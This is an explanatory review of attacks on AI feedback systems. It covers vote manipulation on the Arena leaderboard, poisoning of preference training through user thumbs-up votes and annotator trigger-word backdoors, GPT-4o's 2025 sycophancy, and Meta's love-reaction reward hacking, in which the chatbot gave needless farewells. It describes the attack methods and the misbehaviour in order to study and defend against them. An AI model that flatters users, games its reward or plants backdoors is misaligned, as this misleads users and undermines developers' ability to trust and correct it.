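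The second defence ignored individual votes that contradicted the existing scores too strongly. At its strictest setting, it discarded a vote for the weaker model whenever the stronger one had more than a 70% chance of winning. With this setting, voting in every contest gained six or seven places instead of about ten, and one version of the simpler attack gained three instead of five.

This filter could distort the ranking even if everyone voted honestly. If A normally beats B in 75 out of 100 contests, the filter discards B's 25 wins and makes A appear unbeatable. It would also make a score that was too low harder to correct. Min and colleagues report how much the filter reduces the attacker's gain but don't measure these effects.

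The Decoder describes a study by researchers at MIT and IBM Research in which removing two of 57,477 votes changed the first-placed model. In both votes, the leader had lost to a model ranked below 40th. The lead was therefore extremely small, and a filter that discards unlikely results could decide which model ranks first. The researchers searched for the votes whose removal would matter most, so the result doesn't mean that any two false votes could have had the same effect.

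### What Arena has changed

Both teams ran all their attacks in simulation and told the operators about the problem in August and September 2024, before publishing. The operators added a note to the paper by Huang and colleagues stating that they knew of no attempts to manipulate the existing leaderboard. The note is evidence against large, obvious campaigns, but careful attackers are hard to distinguish from honest voters, so the operators could have missed smaller ones.

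An older version of LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* listed Sybil attacks as a concern and mentioned plans for statistical checks and optional logins. By early 2025, according to Huang and colleagues, the site already had bot protection, rate limits and a way of identifying malicious users, and was adding logins and CAPTCHAs. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025) records that on 14 July 2025 the site strengthened its handling of repeated prompts and its detection of answers that reveal a model's identity. This detection stops voters from identifying a model by asking its name, but not from recognising its style.

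Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dates from 30 April 2026 and has no section on vote security. Arena may not want to publish details that would help attackers, but without them outsiders can't judge how well its current defences work.

The policy requires at least 1,000 votes before a new model joins the leaderboard. This helps because false votes, like false star ratings, do the most damage early on. Suppose a new model has won half of 1,000 contests against equally strong opponents. Fifty false votes would raise its score by about 17 points on the Arena scale, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. After 20,000 honest votes, the same fifty would add less than one point. But Arena may show new and leading models more often, which would make an attacker's target easier to find.

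Arena now lists a range of plausible ranks alongside each model's exact position. This makes it clearer when a one-place lead means little, though the developer of the top-ranked model can still advertise first place.

Like Community Notes, Arena must choose how much of its data to make public. In 2025, LMArena promised to publish all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July of that year, but Arena now says it shares only a portion of its voting data. Publishing less makes the stronger form of Min's attack harder, but it also hinders outside checks. Arena shares some conversation data with companies to help them improve their models, so dishonest feedback could also reach their training data.

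A company can also improve its position without false votes by entering a model designed to please voters. In April 2025, the site's operators disclosed that Meta had not made it clear enough that the version of Llama 4 Maverick it entered was customised for human preference. They released more than 2,000 contest results and tightened their rules, according to a statement quoted by Willison (2025). Arena's current policy still allows companies to test several versions privately before release, and they can use the results to choose the one voters like best.

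## User votes that plant false claims in a language model

Unlike false votes on a leaderboard, which change a model's rank, false votes in training data could change what the model tells other people. Many chatbots have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and developers can use the votes to train later versions. *AI Integrity* (2026), which covers hidden manipulation of language models, lists thumbs-up ratings as a way to poison a model without access to the developer's systems. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether a single user could plant false claims this way.

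### Upvoting an answer that came up by chance

The user in this study controls the prompts and the votes, but the model writes every answer, so the user has to get the model to produce a false claim before upvoting it. Hillel and colleagues do this by asking the model to pick at random between an ordinary statement and a false one. The user upvotes the false statement when it comes up and can downvote the ordinary one when it doesn't. The developer later trains the model on these conversations along with everyone else's, which makes the false statement more probable. The change partly carries over to plain questions on the same subject, so people who never saw the original prompt may get the false answer.

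The choice has to be uncertain for the vote to have much effect, because the user can't upvote a false answer the model never gives, and training can't make an answer more probable if the model always gives it. In tests of the random choice, GPT-5 gave the false answer 43% of the time and the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 did so 47% of the time. Zephyr, the 7-billion-parameter model used for the main results, included it in 68% of its answers, sometimes with other text around it. The researchers used GPT-5 only for this check and did not train it.

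### Learning from single votes and from pairs

Training with a separate reward model is not the only way to use human feedback. Hillel and colleagues used two methods that adjust the policy directly. Both rely on the quantity

r(x, y) = ln[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

which measures how much more probable the policy π has made answer y to prompt x than it was under the starting model π_ref. It is zero for every answer when training begins.

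KTO, short for Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, learns from single votes, so it suits thumbs-up buttons. For each vote it tries to reduce

1 − σ(f · β · (r − z))

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)), f is 1 for an upvote and −1 for a downvote, and z is the policy's KL divergence from the starting model. The constant β controls how strongly the loss responds to changes in r. An upvote pushes the answer's r above the policy's general drift, and a downvote pushes it below.

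DPO, or Direct Preference Optimization, needs pairs of answers to the same prompt. It fits the policy so that

P(a preferred to b) = σ(β · (r_a − r_b))

matches the recorded choices. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with βr as the score, so the policy takes over the reward model's job. Training can widen the gap between the two scores by making the preferred answer more probable or the rejected one less probable.

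### What 200 poisoned examples changed

In the main experiments, Hillel and colleagues trained Zephyr on 2,000 examples. They constructed 200 to represent the attacker's feedback and took the other 1,800 from a public dataset to represent feedback from ordinary users. They then tested the model without the original prompt, usually by making it choose between the false statement and an ordinary one. In open-ended tests, GPT-4o judged whether the model's answer contained or reflected the planted content.

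| Planted content and method | False option chosen | Appeared in open answers |
|---|---|---|
| Invented animals, KTO | 51%, up from 5% | no lasting effect |
| Invented animals, KTO, with the plain question added to the prompt | 65%, up from 5% | no lasting effect |
| False financial news, KTO | 81%, up from 34% | no lasting effect |
| Insecure code, KTO | 53% | 60% |
| Invented animals, DPO | 11% | 5% |

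The forced-choice results for KTO are large, but picking at random between the two options would select the false one half the time. At 51%, the model had stopped preferring the ordinary statement but did not favour the false one. Adding the plain question to the attacker's prompt raised the figure clearly above 50%, probably because the model then learned to connect the false answer with that question.

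False financial news reached the highest figure but also started from the highest baseline. The untouched model chose the false headline about a third of the time, which the researchers attribute to small models' tendency to make things up about ambiguous financial questions. They argue that the high baseline makes their result conservative, but it could equally mean that the model had no firm knowledge for the votes to overcome.

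Scores on a short general-knowledge test barely changed in any of these experiments, so a developer who checked only that kind of benchmark would have no reason to suspect a problem.

The experiment simulated the votes and the conversations. According to the paper's appendix, a script assembled the training examples largely from prepared statements and assigned the votes. The separate tests of the random choice make it plausible that a real user could collect similar examples, but they don't show that a company would train on them.

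### Choosing a false claim and stating it

Few people ask a chatbot to choose between two prepared statements, so open answers are a better guide to practical harm. The attack mostly failed to plant invented animals and false news in open answers. When Hillel and colleagues used datasets of 1,000 to 5,000 examples, with 10% to 40% poisoned, the model reverted to its ordinary answers every time. In a preliminary run with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, the planted content appeared in 16% of open answers. An attacker who supplied 5,000 votes and half of all the feedback would be privileged in practice and easy to notice.

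The two kinds of test also used different training settings, which may account for part of the gap between the 65% and 16% results. For the open tests, the researchers adjusted the model one-fifth as much at each step and went through the data three times instead of once, to keep the model's writing from collapsing.

In another experiment, the researchers inserted plain questions with false answers straight into the training data, again using 200 poisoned examples out of 2,000. The model then chose the false claim 97% of the time and gave it in 93% of open answers. Preference training can evidently plant a fact, but the fact mostly fails to transfer from an odd prompt, in which the model is told to choose at random, to an ordinary question.

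Insecure code was the exception. The votes favoured programs that switched off a security check on web connections, and the model did this in 60% of its open solutions. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model do more of something it can already do than to override what it has learned with a new concept. The setting that switches off the check is a normal part of a common programming library, so the model had no false fact to learn. Users can also easily miss a flaw like this because the program still works.

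DPO had much weaker effects than KTO on the same data. Hillel and colleagues call the effects "comparable", but DPO brought the forced-choice figure to only 11%, against 51% or 65% for KTO. Its rate in open answers was also small, at 5%, though KTO did no better at this dataset size. The attack therefore isn't unique to KTO, but the results give little support to the claim that both methods are equally vulnerable.

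*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) found a similar gap with a different attack, in which 10% of the DPO pairs taught models to criticise AI when a certain subject came up. Two models learned to prefer the attacker's answer in nearly all the poisoned training pairs, but gave such answers to only 30% and 7% of new prompts. This may be because DPO rewards a gap between two answers and doesn't directly make the preferred one likely.

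Suppose, for illustration, that a model gives an ordinary answer 10% of the time, a false one 0.1% of the time, and various other answers the rest of the time. If training cuts the ordinary answer to 1% and raises the false one to 2%, the model now favours the false answer two to one when it must choose between them. In open answers, the false claim still appears only once in 50.

An attacker who can design the training pairs can do more than a user who can only vote. *DPOison-VL* (2026) describes an attack on a model that handles both images and text. Carefully constructed pairs made up 8% of the data, and they remained effective through five rounds of DPO training.

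### Annotators who mislabel on purpose

Earlier research mostly considered attackers among the annotators whom developers recruit to compare answers. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, studied an annotator who adds a secret trigger word to harmful requests and marks the more harmful of two answers as better. The annotator aims to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the trigger is present, so that anyone who knows the word can get the model to comply with harmful requests.

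Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons (212 conversations) cut the reward model's accuracy in recognising the safer answer from 75% to 44% when the trigger was present. But the attacker had to mislabel about 5% (roughly 2,100 conversations) before the backdoor reliably reached the finished language model. The attacker, an annotator, has no direct control over the answers or their scores while the developer trains the language model.

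This annotator has less of an advantage over a chatbot user than one might expect. Hillel and colleagues describe earlier attackers as typically controlling both the prompt and the answer, but Rando and Tramèr's annotator, like the user, has to choose between answers that a model wrote. The annotator's advantages are that the model at this stage readily produces harmful answers and that the developer has requested the labels for training.

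*RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) restricts the attacker further, to reversing existing preference labels without altering prompts or adding a trigger. The aim is to make the model's answers longer, which would raise costs for users who pay by length. The attacker starts with pairs in which annotators preferred the shorter answer, excludes those whose reversal would most affect safety, and reverses the ones with the largest difference in length.

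After the attacker reversed 5% of the labels in this way, the trained model gave a longer answer than an unpoisoned model to 73% of prompts. When the attacker instead picked the 5% at random from pairs whose preferred answer was shorter, the figure was 57%. The average answer grew from 63 tokens to 86 with the selected labels and to 74 with the random ones. The selected labels also did less damage to safety, so the stronger attack would have been harder to detect. However, to select the labels, the attacker needs to search the whole dataset and have a clean reward model for comparison. An individual annotator sees only a small part of the data and would probably get results closer to those from random selection.

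A newer study, *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026), casts doubt on how far the 5% result generalises. It tested trigger attacks on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. In the smallest model, poisoning 5% of the reward model's data had no meaningful effect on its own, while with DPO, poisoning 2% was enough for the attack to work.

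Sanderson and colleagues then also poisoned the preceding stage, supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers. Poisoning both stages worked, although poisoning the reward data alone had not. Rando and Tramèr had also used poisoned conversations in both stages, which might explain why their attack succeeded. But they write that it also works when the supervised data are clean, so the two studies still disagree about whether poisoning the reward data alone is enough.

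### Does the number of poisoned examples matter more than their share?

A small number of false votes can plant a claim in a model even when ordinary votes far outnumber them. Hillel and colleagues varied the amounts of poisoned and ordinary feedback in the financial-news experiment. With 100 poisoned examples and 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false claim 73% of the time. In the main experiment, with 200 poisoned examples and 1,800 ordinary ones, it did so 81% of the time. The researchers conclude that success depends mainly on the absolute number of poisoned examples.

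The best evidence for this idea comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving each larger model proportionally more text, and tried to make them produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred poisoned documents were not enough at any size, but 250 worked at every size, even though they made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and only 0.00016% of the largest model's.

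The same pattern held in fine-tuning, which is closer to learning from votes. Souly and colleagues taught Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

A trigger phrase almost never occurs in clean data, so the added clean examples don't contradict the poisoned ones. Hillel and colleagues explain their own result similarly, saying that ordinary feedback mostly concerns other subjects and so doesn't cancel the attacker's. Suppose 20 false votes favor a false answer over a true one, and five honest users comparing the same pair choose the true one. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these votes predicts that people will prefer the false answer 80% of the time. If each answer has its own score, 10,000 honest votes on other questions don't change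 this prediction, but another 95 honest votes on the same pair reduce it to 17%.

Dilution should therefore protect a model best on subjects that many honest users ask about and vote on. It would offer little protection for claims about an obscure person or an invented animal. The calculation is a rough guide, because a neural network uses the same parameters for many questions, so unrelated votes can still have some effect.

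*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found that adding clean examples to 600 poisoned ones made a fine-tuned model more likely to adopt the planted persona, provided the clean examples were of the same kind as the poisoned ones. When the clean examples were general instructions, the model almost never adopted it. In a dataset of fixed size, the effect also nearly vanished once 60% or more of the examples were poisoned. Neither the number nor the share of poisoned examples is enough to predict these results.

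The answer also depends on the kind of harm measured. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied how much worse a model becomes at predicting clean text after poisoning with no trigger or target. The loss of quality was roughly proportional to ε^a, where ε is the poisoned share of the training text and the exponent a varied with model size and training time. Adding clean data should reduce this kind of damage because it lowers ε.

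There is still little evidence that the number of false votes matters more than their share. That evidence comes from forced choices on one subject, and the smallest reported share was about 1%. If a company trained on a million votes, 100 false ones would make up 0.01%, far below any share that Hillel and colleagues tested. Souly's attacks worked at much smaller shares, but the attacker wrote the training text and didn't need the behaviour to carry over to prompts without the trigger. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis which found that an attacker who adds preferences to a fixed dataset may need many of them.

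### Later training and untested filters

Training on clean data afterwards may work better than mixing it in. Souly and colleagues found that further clean training gradually weakened a backdoor, though the speed depended on how they had planted it. In Sanderson's experiments, clean preference training almost eliminated a backdoor planted during the supervised stage. Some trace apparently remained, because a small amount of poison in the preference data brought the backdoor back.

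Planted opinions can fade too. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) added slanted public comments to models' initial training text to make the models favour one of two named entities. After later instruction training, about 40% of the effect remained in a model with 65 million parameters, and under 15% in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion. However, the study tested planted text rather than votes, and the later training used clean data. If a developer kept training on user feedback, the attacker could vote again.

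Either approach requires data that the developer can trust, and user votes alone can't provide that assurance. *Phantom Transfer* (2026), which studied poisoning that survives data filtering, found that mixing in clean examples could weaken the attack but noted that the defender needs enough of them.

A limited search of research papers found no direct replication of *LLM Hypnosis* and no filter tested against its attack. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes versions of DPO that tolerate a limited number of reversed labels. Its method assumes that the attacker reverses labels on existing pairs, but Hillel's attacker also chooses the prompts, and therefore the subjects the feedback covers.

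*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends watching for accounts that submit feedback unusually fast, sudden shifts in ratings from one region, and votes that arrive in bursts or at regular intervals. These signs would help most against automated campaigns. A person who cast 100 votes over several months might show none of these signs, but limiting each person's influence could still reduce the effect of those votes.

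Developers could also discard votes on text that the user had supplied, since most of Hillel's poisoned prompts contain the wording of the answer that the user later upvotes. This filter would lose some honest feedback, because people often ask chatbots to repeat or edit their own words. It might also miss the insecure-code attack, where the prompt asks for a particular setting and the model writes the rest of the program. Hillel and colleagues, who contacted major chatbot providers about the weakness, acknowledge that commercial systems may have safeguards that outsiders can't evaluate.

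## Chatbots trained on thumbs-up and love reactions

The votes in *LLM Hypnosis* were dishonest, but sincere votes can also distort training. People tend to reward answers that please them, and they react at some points in a conversation more than at others. A model trained to earn more reactions can learn to exploit both tendencies without giving better answers. OpenAI and Meta have both described this in their own chatbots.

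### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the model became noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more prone to agree with or flatter users even at the expense of accuracy or good judgement. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

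OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update combined changes to how OpenAI used feedback, memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from ChatGPT users.

The update did well in most of the checks before launch. Offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared material, generally looked good. So did an A/B test with a small number of users, which measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A model trained to earn upvotes should get more of them, so the votes were not an independent check on the new reward. None of the launch evaluations specifically tracked sycophancy.

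Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the users who had tried it seemed to like it. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, the company had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

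OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests, give hands-on testing more weight, and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B results look good. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction, without explaining how it would measure that satisfaction.

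### How much OpenAI established about the cause

OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It thinks user votes probably amplified the shift, because they sometimes favour agreeable answers. The company calls this an "early assessment" and writes only that each change "may have played a part". It published no reward weights, no sycophancy rates from before and after the update, and no results from training the same model without the votes. The account therefore shows that OpenAI added the reward and that the updated model was more sycophantic, but not that the reward caused the increase in sycophancy.

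The explanation is plausible in theory. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that preference training increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among high-scoring answers. Suppose a model agrees with a mistaken user in 20 of 100 sampled answers, but in five of the ten that score highest. Training on those ten pushes the agreement rate from 20% towards 50%. The paper describes public accounts of such incidents as "consistent with" this mechanism, which does not establish that the mechanism caused them.

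User approval may also have influenced GPT-4o before April. In its first statement, OpenAI said it already used thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes to shape its models. To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model*, a Wall Street Journal report, adds that researchers trained updates to GPT-4o on millions of users' choices between two answers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, blamed "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" for the problem, according to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025). If he was right, a reward added in the final update cannot fully explain it.

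A New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, gives a different account of the tests. As The Decoder summarises it, the new version won the A/B tests because users came back more often, and the team responsible for the model's tone warned that it was too sycophantic. OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. In both accounts, testers had doubts and the company overrode them, but the accounts differ on how specific the warning was. The return visits also matter for OpenAI's promised remedy, because a measure of long-term satisfaction based on them might have favoured the same model.

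### Meta's experiment with love reactions

Meta has published a more direct test of training on user reactions. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in the weight given to "love" reactions, the hearts that users of Meta AI can add to an answer. They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. This is a correlation, and people who already enjoy the chatbot may both give more hearts and keep using it.

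Users gave hearts to about 0.1% of messages. To build the reward model, the researchers collected a million examples from real conversations and oversampled answers with hearts until these made up 10% of the data. The model took up to ten turns of conversation and the latest answer as input and estimated the chance of a heart. Unlike a Bradley–Terry model, it was trained on single answers rather than comparisons between answers. Every answer without a heart counted as a negative example, although people presumably like many answers without reacting to them.

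The reward model predicted hearts well. It scored an answer with a heart higher than one without about 85% of the time. Across ten earlier chatbot versions, none trained directly to earn hearts, its average scores correlated at 0.95 with changes in the real rate of hearts.

The researchers then used it to train a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts in a live A/B test.

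| | Love weight 0 | Love weight 0.1 | Love weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in love reactions | baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in offline tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |

A 28% increase means about 1,280 hearts per million answers instead of 1,000. Han and colleagues calculated statistical significance as if every prompt were independent, but one person can send many prompts, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. The 28% gain passed their test by a wide margin, but the 9.7% gain only just passed (p = 0.034) and might not pass a stricter test.

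The version with the highest weight also showed reward hacking, or earning a high score by exploiting flaws in the reward. It sometimes ended conversations for no reason, and it repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have a heart, because people often react as a pleasant conversation ends. The reward model learned to associate farewells with hearts, although a farewell doesn't make the preceding conversation better. Han and colleagues report visible hacking only at the highest weight, but "bye" had already become almost three times as common at the lower one. Both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

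Farewells can explain only a small part of the gain in hearts. Even if every extra "bye" attracted hearts at twice the normal rate, farewells would account for about 21 of the 280 additional hearts per million answers. A more cheerful tone is a likelier source of the rest. The largest increases came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

The paper describes the loss of helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but these percentages mean little because Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero. The baseline and the highest-weight version differ by 0.25, and for two answers with that score gap, the formula predicts that people would prefer the better one about 56% of the time. This loss is modest, but it contradicts the paper's claim of a 28% gain "while maintaining helpfulness and safety".

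Adding a reward also reduces the relative influence of the others. With a love weight of 0.3, helpfulness falls from 70% of the total weight to 54%, although its weight hasn't changed. A similar effect may have weakened OpenAI's primary reward.

A more accurate reward model might not have helped. Training raised the average predicted chance of a heart by 18% and 33% in the two versions, and real hearts increased too. The hearts were the weaker proxy because they reflected tone and timing more than quality. Han and colleagues found that their reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones and sometimes penalised appropriate refusals.

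### Four biases in how people react

Meta reached a more cautious conclusion in its work on AI characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes this work across 15 model versions. The main reward came from trained annotators, who chose the more engaging of two answers. The team also built models to predict user behaviour, including whether someone would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation within ten minutes. In a small study, these two predictions largely agreed with the main reward model about which chatbot versions were better. But the team judged such predictions unsuitable for direct optimisation because of four biases in the data.

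Users often react late in a conversation. Suppose a user asks for a travel plan, the chatbot asks about the budget, and the user gives a thumbs-up only to the finished plan. The question improved the plan but received no credit. A reward model trained on such records scores long, concrete answers higher than questions, so a policy can score well by guessing the budget and writing the plan immediately. The drop in follow-up questions in the love experiment is consistent with this.

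Users also tend to give a thumbs-up as they leave, when conversations are full of thanks and good wishes. A chatbot trained on these reactions can therefore earn a high reward by flattering the user or saying goodbye at any point in the conversation. Nie and colleagues at Meta write that this reproduces ChatGPT's sycophancy problem, but that is their interpretation, since OpenAI's account does not mention the ends of conversations.

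The balance of positive and negative reactions differs between tasks, such as romantic role-play and image requests. Suppose one task receives 90 upvotes and 10 downvotes, and another receives 50 of each. A model that scores answers only by task would rank a random upvoted answer above a random downvoted one about 74% of the time, counting ties as half. A reward model can therefore look accurate even if it has learned little about answer quality. Hearts also cluster in certain kinds of conversation, so the 85% figure in the love study may partly reflect this shortcut. During training, a policy could exploit the shortcut by steering answers towards the kinds of conversation that people reward more often.

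The fourth bias comes from earlier turns. A user who has just praised the chatbot is more likely to give its next answer a thumbs-up, whatever that answer contains. Nie and colleagues found that their reward models relied too much on earlier signs of satisfaction and too little on the latest answer. A weak answer in a happy conversation can then outscore a good answer in a tense one. If a developer optimised whole conversations, the policy might also learn to put users in a good mood early to raise its later scores.

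The paper gives no measurements of the four biases, so their relative importance is unclear. A filter for fake accounts would not remove them, because all four can arise from honest feedback.

### Why Meta used the signals only for ranking

Nie and colleagues kept the thumbs-up and continuation predictions as additional scores for rejection sampling. In this procedure, a model writes several answers to a prompt, and the highest-scoring one becomes a training example if its score passes a minimum. The reward can select the most flattering answer, but only from those an existing model has written. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained keeps changing, so a small bias can grow over many steps.

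The team also cites the failure of its twelfth version. A reward model trained on user traffic scored that version's answers above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for typical successful versions. But in the live test, average engagement among active users fell by 2.9%. The team attributes this to reward-model overfitting and afterwards aimed to keep the win rate below 65%. It does not report the effect of thumbs-up predictions separately, so the failure is better evidence against optimizing too hard for a learned reward than against using user signals.

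Ranking alone does not prevent reward hacking. The love experiment also repeatedly chose the best of four answers and trained on the result, over roughly 10,000 steps, and still produced the unnecessary farewells. Meta's later approach differs mainly in giving user signals a smaller role and using them in fewer rounds. Because the team repeats the procedure for each new version, biases could still accumulate, though probably more slowly.

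*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, 2026) compared ranking with reinforcement learning on a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where most of the authors work. Both methods used the same reward, which combined predictions of many user behaviours. In simulated conversations, ranking made users agree with the chatbot more often. Reinforcement learning made them agree less, although the reward favoured agreement. It also lengthened the chatbot's average turn from 116 to 253 words without adding much content.

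The same study tested a reward for user agreement alone. Ranking by this reward produced 95% of the combined reward's gain in predicted return visits. A model can therefore appear to improve on a longer-term measure by becoming more agreeable. The users in these conversations were simulated and may not react as real users do.

### What outsiders can check

Outsiders have to take much of this evidence on trust because they don't have the underlying data. Han and colleagues removed the numbers from the chart behind their 0.95 correlation, so readers cannot recalculate it. Their live experiment is the best evidence that training on reactions changes a chatbot's behaviour, because the three versions differed only in the love weight and Meta had little reason to invent the embarrassing farewells. But the study did not measure whether the chatbot agreed with false claims, so it cannot confirm OpenAI's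 explanation of sycophancy.

OpenAI has since explained a less serious problem in more detail. According to Shrivastava's *OpenAI fixes ChatGPT bug that made it overuse goblin and gremlin metaphors*, the company traced the overuse to rewards for a playful "Nerdy" personality. It reported that mentions of goblins rose 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and that most of the mentions in GPT-5.4 came from that personality, which accounted for a small share of use. OpenAI's explanation of the April 2025 update would have been much easier to assess with similar figures, such as rates of sycophancy with and without the vote-based reward.

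Researchers can at least test the behaviour of released models. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds compared with its predecessor. It also cites research by the nonprofit AI lab Transluce that found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce potentially delusional beliefs. Such tests can detect an improvement, but not whether it came from a change in how OpenAI uses thumbs-up votes.

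## Optimising a language model against a learned reward

Meta's chatbot learned to say needless goodbyes from users' honest reactions, because training reinforced whatever the reward model scored highly. Such training can first improve a model and then make it worse. The example below shows this with made-up values for a language model that has three possible outputs.

| Output | True quality | Learned reward | Probability |
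|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.02 |

The reward model scores C, the worst output, above the other two. This error is easy to miss because C is rare. If a tester drew random pairs of different outputs, the reward model would rank about 92% of them correctly.

The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is best-of-n selection, which samples n outputs and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. Here it returns C if C appears at all, which has a probability of 1 − 0.98ⁿ. It returns B only if every sample is B, with probability 0.49ⁿ, and otherwise returns A. The expected true quality is therefore

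0.4 × (1 − 0.98ⁿ) + 0.9 × (0.98ⁿ − 0.49ⁿ) + 0.6 × 0.49ⁿ

| n | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of C | Expected learned reward | Expected true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 86% | 6% | 8% | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 67% | under 0.1% | 33% | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 13% | under 0.1% | 87% | 0.64 | 0.47 |

Going from one sample to four mostly replaces B with A. By then B has almost disappeared, and further samples mainly make C more likely to appear. With 19 or more samples, selection does worse than taking the first output. The learned reward rises throughout, so a developer tracking only that number would see steady progress.

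Training with a KL penalty produces the same pattern. The formula for the best penalised policy gives an expected quality of 0.86 at β = 0.03 and 0.55 at β = 0.005.

Whether this happens depends on how the reward model's errors affect the ranking. If C's learned reward were 0.61 instead of 0.64, A would rank first and expected quality would climb towards 0.9 as n grew. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a simpler case, in which a reward model adds the same constant to every score, making them all wrong but doing no harm because the order is still right.

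### A reward model in place of people

Measuring over-optimisation in a real language model is expensive because people would have to judge outputs at every stage. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this cost by replacing human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores they treated as the truth. They used the gold model to label pairs of answers, and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and measured how the gold score changed.

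They measured the policy's movement as d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-n selection, they calculated the KL divergence as log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms, which gives 3.6 for n = 100. The gain in gold score followed one formula for best-of-n selection and another for reinforcement learning:

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

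The constants α and β depend on the method and the proxy. Roughly, α describes how fast quality improves at first, and β describes how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. In best-of-n selection, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. In reinforcement learning, the score peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), and the gain disappears at about 2.7 times that distance. The reinforcement learning formula for the gold score can't hold very close to the start, where its slope would be infinite.

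Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted well the results for up to 60,000.

Larger proxies allowed more improvement and less over-optimisation, and the constants changed smoothly with proxy size. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times barely helped, while training on 8,000 different comparisons clearly did. The experiments covered only two policy sizes. The larger policy started out better and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

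Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n selection to achieve the same gain, so the same KL divergence doesn't mean the same amount of optimisation in both methods. A KL penalty made training settle earlier but didn't change the gold score at any given KL divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

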